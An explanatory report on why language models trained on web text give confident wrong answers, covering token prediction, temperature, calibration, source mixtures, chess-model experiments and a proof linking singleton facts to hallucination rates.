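# Why language models trained on internet text give confident wrong answers, and how fine-tuning and prompting reduce them

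## How language models are trained, and what a confident wrong answer is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, which sometimes state falsehoods in the same confident wording as truths. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report that on 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, through its app: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Kalai is an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. In three attempts, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

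The words "if you know" allowed the model to decline, but it gave a date every time. No single reply contained any sign of a problem. The problem became apparent only when the question was repeated and the dates disagreed. Explaining this requires some knowledge of how the model computes its output.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, some whole words and others fragments. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, breaks into D, EEP, SEE and K. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A real model would also give small probabilities to thousands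 of other tokens. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it.

Those probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model works through a huge text collection and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to predict each next token better. "Better" has an exact meaning here. The quantity that pretraining minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

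loss = average of −log p(the token that actually came next, given the text before it)

If the next word is "all", the example model's loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. Suppose the four words follow this phrase in the training text 44, 33, 15 and 8 per cent of the time. The example model's average loss is then 1.21. A model that gives "all" a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05 has a higher average loss, 1.75, because its loss is large in the 56% of cases where the next word is not "all". A model that gives every word 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39. The true proportions give the lowest possible average loss, so training to reduce the loss pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

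The model's confidence is about which text comes next, and the loss formula doesn't measure whether that text is true. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, points out that pretraining data carry no labels marking statements as true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent writing. If a web page gives the wrong birthday for someone, predicting that wrong date lowers the loss.

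### From probabilities to an answer

To write, the program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, computes a new distribution and picks again. It can pick in several ways. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "that" would turn up after "So long and thanks for" about eight times in a hundred. Temperature, written T, adjusts the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 again:

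qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

For the textbook's four words this gives:

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At temperature T = 1, the program samples from the model's distribution. As T approaches 0, it increasingly picks the most probable token, which is called greedy choice. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Text Generation* that a very peaked distribution can produce repetitive text and a flat one incoherent text. The lecture slides in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* caricature unrestricted sampling with an example that describes Paris as "accordion Tuesday gravel".

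Sampling from a distribution spread thinly over many dates can produce three different birthdays in three attempts. At a temperature near zero, the app would have repeated one date, which would have seemed more trustworthy but very probably still have been wrong.

Pretraining on web pages, books and other text produces a base model, which only continues documents. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through post-training, which includes all training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements about which of several responses is better. Another kind of reinforcement learning uses mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check.

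### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. The birthday is one example, and the *Nature* version of the same work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives a later one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the assistants declined to answer or asked for context.

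Researchers use the word "hallucination" for much more than confident wrong answers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Others also count answers that openly express doubt, or that conflict with an instruction. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination is different from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had kept the two apart. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

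Some similar failures should be treated separately because they have different causes and remedies. One is misreading the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 returned "2" or "3" in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues classify this as "intrinsic" hallucination, which contradicts the prompt, whereas "extrinsic" hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, but the task is difficult partly because the model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right count.

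Reasoning errors are a separate problem. A model may give someone's birth and death years correctly and then subtract them wrongly. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of such errors, puts failures to recall a fact and failures to interpret or connect facts in separate classes, though it counts both as hallucinations. Working through the steps more carefully can fix the subtraction, but it can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training text.

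Deception requires more than a false answer. *HACK* (2025) uses a distinction from Evans and colleagues (2021) between an untruthful answer, which is false, and a dishonest one, which departs from the model's internal "beliefs". It is not obvious what a belief would be in a table of weights, but the distinction is of some help in the birthday case. A model hiding the right date could have given the same false date each time. Three incompatible dates fit better with the model having no stored date to hide, though they don't prove it.

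Kim and colleagues propose a test that classifies wrong answers using only the model's outputs. They rephrase a question without adding hints, vary the instructions and sampling settings, and look for a correct answer among the results. If they find one, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If they find none and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases. The test is a poor measure of what a model has stored when the answer is easy to guess. Ten random guesses at a yes/no question will almost surely include the right answer, which the test would count as accessible knowledge. Ten guesses at a birthday are much less likely to include the right one,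 because there are 365 possible answers.

### Declining to answer

When a question has one right answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong, or abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, to show why abstentions should be counted separately. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, getting 24% right compared with 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about one in four right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got nearly one in two.

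### Calibration

Abstaining at the right moments takes some measure of how likely an answer is to be right, and that measure has to be reliable. The property in question is calibration: of the answers given a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out right. The usual illustration is weather forecasting. Take ten days. Clouds threaten on the first five, and it rains on four of them. The other five look fair, and it rains on one. Three forecasters covered the same ten days:

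| Forecaster | Chance of rain, cloudy days | Chance of rain, fair days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The calibration error groups the forecasts by the stated figure, takes the gap between that figure and how often it rained, and averages the gaps. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), and lower is better. Forecaster A is calibrated. So is B, who says "fifty-fifty" every day and is no help to anyone. C points the right way on eight days out of ten, exactly as often as A does, but C's two misses come with total certainty. (Ten forecasts make the arithmetic easy; a real evaluation needs hundreds.)

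Calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. If a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates when completing an obscure person's birthday, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from them will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for facts that are rare in the training text. The error in such cases comes less from the probabilities than from giving a single date without saying how uncertain it is.

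### Three things called confidence

Writers on the subject use "confidence" for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A language model computes token probabilities for every output, though users of a chat app normally never see them. These probabilities depend on the exact wording, so "3 July" and "July 3rd" have separate probabilities even though they are the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore tested calibration on the meaning of answers, across model families from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones, but post-training and step-by-step reasoning could both ruin calibration.

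Verbal confidence is the certainty that the wording expresses, whether by a number ("I am 80% sure"), a hedge or a flat assertion. The model generates "80%" in the same way as any other token, and nothing in that procedure ties the figure to the probability it computed for the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that either the verbal confidence or the computed probability can be well calibrated while the other is not. They also looked at nine recent developer reports, as an illustration rather than a full survey, and found no calibration figures in any of them, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

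Fluency and exact detail can make an answer sound confident even when it makes no claim to certainty. The answer "03-07" includes no statement of certainty, and the prompt left no room for a hedge because it demanded only a date. But a reader who had written "if you know" would reasonably take a date to mean that the model had the answer. ChatGPT's reply about PGGB did add that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but this qualification concerns the abbreviation and casts no doubt on the invented expansion. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report from earlier studies that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant.

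The model gave a date for Kalai's birthday as plain fact, though it may have spread the probability thinly over many dates. This report explains why a model's computed probabilities, wording and tone fail to match the truth and each other, and which changes to the training text, the prompt or the later training reduce the mismatch. The explanation starts with whose writing the model has learned to predict.

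## Why a model of web text answers like an average of its sources

Text on the web comes from millions of people who differ in how much they know and how careful they are. Food-safety agencies, recipe blogs, and forum users who go by what their mothers did all give answers about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Pretraining pushes the probability a model gives each answer towards how often these people give it, so when a prompt has no hint of who is writing, the model's probabilities blend the answers of everyone who might be writing.

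### The source mixture

The source mixture puts this blend into a formula:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_z P(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z)

In this formula, z is a type of writer, and the sum runs over all types. P(z | prompt) is the weight of a type, the probability that a writer of that type wrote the prompt. P(answer | prompt, z) is the probability that such a writer would then give this answer. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) studies the simplest version, in which k sources each have weight 1/k for every question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) lets the weights depend on the question, as in the formula above.

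Mathematically, this is just the rule for averaging over cases, and it holds however we group the writers. It is worth testing whether a trained model's probabilities shift as though it kept track of who is writing.

Suppose that careful, ordinary and careless writers produce 20%, 60% and 20% of the text about some topic, and are right 95%, 60% and 20% of the time. The middle columns below show the result for a plain prompt, and the last two show it for a prompt that reads like a careful writer's work.

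| Writer type | Right | Weight, plain prompt | Adds | Weight, careful prompt | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 20% | 19% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 60% | 36% | 25% | 15% |
| Careless | 20% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Sampled answer is right | | | 59% | | 82.5% |

By Bayes' rule, each type's new weight is its share of the text times how often that type writes such a prompt, divided by the total for all types. Suppose careful writers use this wording 42 times in a million, ordinary writers 5 times and careless writers 3 times. The products are 0.2 × 42 = 8.4, 0.6 × 5 = 3 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, 12, gives weights of 70%, 25% and 5%. Accuracy rises by more than 23 points although the model has learned nothing new about the topic, which is why a prompt's wording can matter so much.

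### Averaging and voting

The 59% is an average, so it must lie between the worst type's 20% and the best type's 95%. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the sources have equal weights and the program samples from the model's own distribution, at least one source does at least as well as the model. They assume the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly, so more training of the same kind wouldn't help.

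That result covers sampling at temperature 1. A lower temperature makes the most probable answer more probable, which can help or harm depending on whether that answer is true. For example, on one question the truth might have a probability of 0.59 and two different errors 0.25 and 0.16. On another, the truth might have 0.35, an error that many people share 0.50, and a second error 0.15.

| Chance of a right answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
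|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 0.59, errors 0.25 and 0.16 | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| Truth 0.35, errors 0.50 and 0.15 | 35% | 31% | 0% |

Sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the sources, so it helps only when the correct answer is the most common one, though not necessarily the majority. If only a fifth of writers know the correct answer and the others all make different mistakes, the model still answers correctly. If half of those others make the same mistake, as with popular misconceptions, the model repeats that mistake every time.

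The same effect can arise from a single source. Zhang and colleagues also consider a writer who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the writer picks at random half the time. The right answer then has a probability of 0.55 and each wrong one has 0.05, so a model that learns these probabilities and always picks the most likely answer is always right, although the writer is right only 55% of the time. This works only if the mistakes are random, because the model can't distinguish a mistake the writer makes every time from the truth.

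### Chess players below a rating cap

Chess allows a clean test because players have numerical ratings and a program can grade every move. Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 50 million parameters (adjustable weights) to predict the next character in written records of human games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model, ChessFormer 1000, was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. None of them was given ratings, a board or the rules. The researchers measured each model's strength with 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program that can play at reduced levels.

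At a temperature of 0.001, close to greedy choice, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500. They were better than every player whose games they had learned from. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts. To see where it came from, the researchers had Stockfish grade the moves of ChessFormer 1000 in 100 games:

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Chose the best move | Chose one of the best five |
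|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain of about two percentage points, which looks small for so large a jump in rating, is an average over all positions. In most positions the temperature hardly mattered, but in a few it raised the chance of winning by more than five points. This fits the idea of a vote, because a weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then lose the queen, and different weak players blunder in different places.

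ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. The errors that remain at 1500 would then be errors of understanding that players of that strength share. As support, they measured the variety of players' moves in common positions and found less variety with each higher rating cap. However, the measure needs positions that occur more than 100 times, so it mostly misses the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

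Another explanation is that a model of this size may not be able to play much better than 1500, since the two successful models ended at about the same level. Match results in *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a newer chess model, suggest that size is not the only limit. The new model scored 89% against the ChessFormer with the 1500 cap, but only 72% against Chess-GPT, a model of the same size from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). These scores put Chess-GPT about 200 rating points above the ChessFormer. Chess-GPT learned from games with an average rating of 1690. The two models differ in other ways too, but the simplest reading is that Chess-GPT is stronger because it learned from better players, and that a vote among weaker players doesn't make up the difference.

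Zhang and colleagues also lowered the temperature of several ordinary language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and scores improved. On this test, the information is in a passage included in the prompt. The result therefore confirms that low temperature removes noise from answers, but it doesn't show whether low temperature also removes web writers' factual errors.

### Scattered errors and shared ones

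Two follow-ups tested the part about writers more directly. Abreu and colleagues invented people, places and relations that no model could have read about before. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had a fixed false belief about each of the others, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right under greedy choice, because about 20 experts agree on the true answer to any question while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

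*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) also covers the opposite case. Half of the training data was true and half false, and the false half followed either one consistent wrong rule or several. With one wrong rule, small models preferred the true answer to a false one in 47% of comparisons, which is effectively no preference. Splitting the errors over two rules raised this to 79%, and three rules raised it to 83%. The total probability that the models gave to true answers did not rise. It was about 48%, 48% and 42%, though the measure reads somewhat low at this size. The models preferred the true answer more often because the wrong rules split the remaining probability, which left less for each false answer.

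A model can still favor the right answer over a common misconception if the people who hold the misconception write less about the subject than the people who know better. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an equal mix of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If lawyers write 80% of the text on legal questions and doctors write 80% on medical ones, an answer sampled from the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, so the model outscores both sources without taking a majority vote. The proof about sampling doesn't apply here because it assumes that each source's weight is the same for every question.

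Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. In one of their settings, each simulated expert knew just 1% of the facts, yet the model came close to perfect accuracy once there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more outside their own areas. On the web, how closely people stick to what they know varies by topic. People without training write about diets far more often than about contract law.

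### Evidence that models infer the kind of writer

A model with fixed weights would also satisfy the formula. For the weights to change with the prompt, something inside the model has to reflect what kind of writer it is predicting.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed that a network can learn to distinguish kinds of author without labels. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. He then trained a small network to predict the text, with no information about authors. The articles it generated contradicted each other, but 31% were consistent with an author of the first kind and 33% with one of the second. A simple classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy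 from the network's internal activity early in an article. When Andreas set that activity to the average for the first kind, 89% of the statements that followed matched that kind of author's beliefs.

He concludes that it makes little sense to ask what such a model as a whole believes, because only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

A model starts a text with a mix of possible writers, and each sentence it samples changes how much weight each kind of writer gets in the next one. In the earlier example, the first answer to a plain prompt is right 59% of the time. A right answer makes careful writers more likely, and the next answer is then right 69% of the time, while a wrong answer makes careless writers more likely and lowers the figure to 45%. These figures assume that one writer's mistakes are independent of each other. Errors therefore tend to come in runs, with some samples good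 throughout and others bad throughout.

Learning how reliable each source is lowers a model's loss on real text only if errors cluster by source. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) checked for this in a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. About 2.1% of mentions had the label "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article both had it about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label records whether the text presents an event as having happened, and "the talks did not take place" may be accurate reporting, so these figures are at best indirect evidence that false claims cluster.

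The best evidence from human data again comes from chess. Karvonen trained Chess-GPT on 16 million Lichess games, without the players' ratings, and then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activity. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the same network with random weights.

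A probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, Karvonen averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". He could add this vector to the model's activity during play or subtract it. The table gives the share of games won against Stockfish at its lowest level, with a draw counting as half:

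| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After 20 random moves, the record looks like a game between beginners, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model then played far below its ability. Adding the vector raised its performance from 17% to 43%, only about half of the loss. Random moves also lead to strange positions, which are probably harder to play, and that may explain why the recovery was partial. But the vector contains no information about any particular position, so the model must already have been able to find better moves. It played badly because its training rewarded it for predicting the moves a poor player would make in such a game.

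In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style, and that a model groups these sources into a truthful "persona". They tested Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. A probe used Alpaca's internal activity on the question, before the model had written any answer, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, modestly better than guessing.

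They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers, on false answers, or on two ordinary question sets as controls, and tested it on unrelated questions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | A second set of misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
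| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (control) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Knowing that blood type has no influence on personality does not help answer a question about the climate, so Joshi and colleagues attribute the change to a general switch between kinds of source. Their controls rule out mere practice at answering questions. But TruthfulQA has patterns that a model can use to guess the answer. As the researchers point out, many of its questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right. On the second set, true answers brought a gain of only five points, well inside the margin of error of about ten, but the harm from false answers clearly carried over. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can start answering like an unreliable source than that it can be made to answer like a reliable one.

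An experiment on artificial data supports this mechanism. Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on equations in which each symbol had a true and a false meaning, so that 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. Each equation began with its author's name. When some authors were reliable across all symbols, the network also gave true results for a reliable author with a symbol it had never seen that author use. When every author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, the network did not generalize in this way, and it gave false results even for the most reliable author. Probes could read both the true and the false result from the network's activity, whichever one it wrote. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning for truthfulness may only have to change which of the two answers the model gives. However, the input in this experiment included the author's name, while on the web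 a model has to infer the source from the text.

### Prose and code

The formula also applies to answers that are good or bad rather than true or false, such as a chess move, a paragraph or a function in a program. The model predicts what comes next in documents like the one it is given, and most documents are neither terrible nor excellent, so its answers tend to be middling too.

For code, Karvonen's random openings suggest that a model will continue a careless file carelessly, even if it could complete a tidy one well. A file full of unclear names and missing checks looks like the work of a hurried programmer, and the most likely continuation is more of the same. Low temperature should reduce scattered slips, such as typing errors and wrong indices, but not habits that many programmers share. If half of the published examples call an outdated function and 35% call the recommended one,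 as in the shared-error case above, greedy choice will produce the outdated call every time.

Good writers differ from each other more than mediocre ones do. Suppose 100 people describe a sunset. Thirty use the same stock phrase, and the other seventy each find their own words. The stock phrase is then thirty times as probable as any other, although most of the writers avoided it. A low temperature selects the cliché, while a high one lets in clumsy phrases along with fresh ones. Lowering the temperature makes text more correct, because sources share the truth and their errors are scattered, but it also makes the text more banal, because in style the cliché is often what they share.

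### Limits of the account

Writer types are a modelling device, not a list stored inside the network, and many divisions other than careful, ordinary and careless would work. Models also don't always write like a plausible author. Andreas gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died." The model continued that it was the mother's favourite food and that she had always made it for the narrator as a child. No single person would write both sentences. Andreas attributes such failures partly to the difficulty of inferring a hidden author from text alone.

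To answer as well as an expert, a model also needs the expert's ability. P(answer | prompt, z) is the model's estimate of how a type of writer would answer, and for an expert that estimate can be poor. *CHSM8* reports fine-tuning copies of a chess model on the games of 14 famous players, ten of them current top players. For 13 of the 14, the copy predicted the player's moves slightly better than before, by at most 3.2 percentage points. But every copy's playing strength stayed within 40 rating points of the original's, so learning to imitate a grandmaster did not give the model the grandmaster's ability to calculate. Shifting the weights towards experts brings out ability that the model already has, as in Karvonen's experiment, but can't add ability it lacks.

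In another respect, the formula underestimates the model, because it blends answers that some writer would give, while a model can combine facts that no single writer knew. Abreu and colleagues tested this with two-step questions, such as the birthplace of a person's employer, where one expert knew the employer and another knew the birthplace. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the single facts, along with 80,000 two-step examples that each lay within one expert's knowledge. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that no expert could have answered, while simple guessing from word associations would have scored 20%. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Writing "the employer is X" splits the question into two steps that some expert could answer, so the mixture applies again to each step.

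Finally, the account describes base models best. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models after RLHF predict ordinary text consistently worse than the base models they came from. A change in the mixture weights would be enough to explain this, since a model that always writes as one kind of author predicts the others badly. But further training on text prediction did not fully restore the ability, so RLHF may do more than change those weights. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stay closer to the idea of a mixture. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out one of them, the assistant, and refines it. In the formula, this would put nearly all the weight on a single z and also change the answers for that z.

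Both the average and the vote depend on enough people having written the answer down. The collection may have only one page that gives a little-known researcher's birthday, for example, or none.

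## Why correct training text still produces wrong answers about rare facts

Even if every statement in the training text is true, a model that predicts this text well will still invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often it does so. Their proof extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

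The claim that error-free training text still leads to wrong answers needs a proof because some models never write anything false. One such model always answers "I don't know", and another recites documents from that text at random. Both are bad at predicting new text, so pretraining steers a model away from them and, as Kalai and colleagues show, towards making errors.

### Turning a model into a classifier

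The proof compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Kalai and colleagues split all plausible strings on a subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For one person's birthday, V contains the right date and E the 364 wrong ones. In the recognition task, which they call Is-It-Valid, a classifier has to label each string as valid or wrong. Half of the test strings come from the training text and are all valid, and the other half are random errors from E.

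A language model needs no extra training for this task, because it computes a probability for every string. The rule is to label a string valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and wrong otherwise. For the birthday, this threshold is 1/364. The rule's mistakes on the test then set a minimum for the model's mistakes in writing:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

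| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | Probability that the model writes an error |
| err_iiv | Share of the Is-It-Valid test that the threshold rule labels wrongly |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | Number of valid strings divided by number of errors, 1/364 for the birthday |
| δ | Gap between the model's total probability for strings above the threshold and their share of the training distribution |

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. The rule wrongly accepts every error above the threshold. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors fill half of the test in equal shares. The model writes each one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test. Errors above the threshold therefore contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

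Below the threshold, the rule wrongly rejects valid strings. Let b be the share of the training distribution that lies there. Valid strings make up half of the test, so these rejections contribute b/2 to the rule's error rate and b to twice that rate. The model's own total probability below the threshold is at least b − δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors therefore account for at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the results for the two sides of the threshold gives the bound.

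For example, a model that has no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No string has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

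A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound. If the text always gives the date, "I don't know" has probability 1 in the model and 0 in the text, so δ is 1 and the bound is negative.

The bound also applies to models that are too simple to capture a pattern in the text. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use the word "she" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half of the sentences begin with "he" and half with "she", it is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more of the sentence can avoid this error, but no model can work out a birthday that is missing from its training text.

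### Why pretraining keeps δ small

If δ were large, the bound would be worthless. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising cross-entropy loss keeps it small. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by a number s, and divide all probabilities by their new total. Let a be the share of the training distribution above the threshold and m the model's total probability there. The loss becomes:

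loss(s) = loss(1) − a ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)m)

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is m − a, which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Suppose 70% of the training distribution lies above the threshold but the model gives those strings only 60%. Multiplying their probabilities by 1.56 and then renormalizing brings the model's total to 70% and lowers the loss by about 0.02.

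The argument depends on the model being flexible enough to make this adjustment and being trained until it does. A small δ is also a weak property, since δ compares two totals at a single threshold. Developers could check δ by comparing how many training samples and how many of the model's outputs lie above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4 as evidence that base models are calibrated in practice. In those tests, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy.

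### Estimating what the text leaves out

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv, which can't be determined by inspecting a text collection, with a simple count. A fact is arbitrary if no rule implies it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, which a model can learn only by encountering it. Systematic facts, such as sums, follow from rules, so a model can get them right without having encountered them.

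The singleton rate is the number of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a collection has ten birthday statements, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one about each of two people whose obituaries appeared in local newspapers. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

The singleton rate also estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next statement will be about someone who is not yet in the collection. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If you take one statement out of the collection, at least one of the other nine will mention the same person unless the statement is a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the share of statements about someone whom none of the others mention, so it's a reasonable guess for the probability that the next statement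 will be about someone new. Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but the error shrinks as the collection grows.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all other answers. If the text doesn't contain someone's birthday, the trained model can't depend on it, so the proof can treat the date as though someone drew it after training. Whatever dates the threshold rule accepts, it then gets half of this person's part of the test wrong on average. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method that uses N examples gives a model with

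err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the 2 is there because both the right answer and "I don't know" are valid. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method comes close to this minimum, with an error rate of at most the singleton rate plus 13/√N. The table works out both results for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0:

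| Birthday statements in the training data | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for the best calibrated method |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem with the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. A United Nations University post for general readers repeats the rule. It is close to the theorem's bound for very large collections, which is 19.5% rather than 20% because of the term 2/|E|. For smaller collections the guarantee is much weaker, and below roughly 330,000 statements the theorem gives no guarantee. This doesn't mean that models trained on less text make fewer errors, because the bound weakens through its √N term, which allows for unlucky samples and slack in the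 proof.

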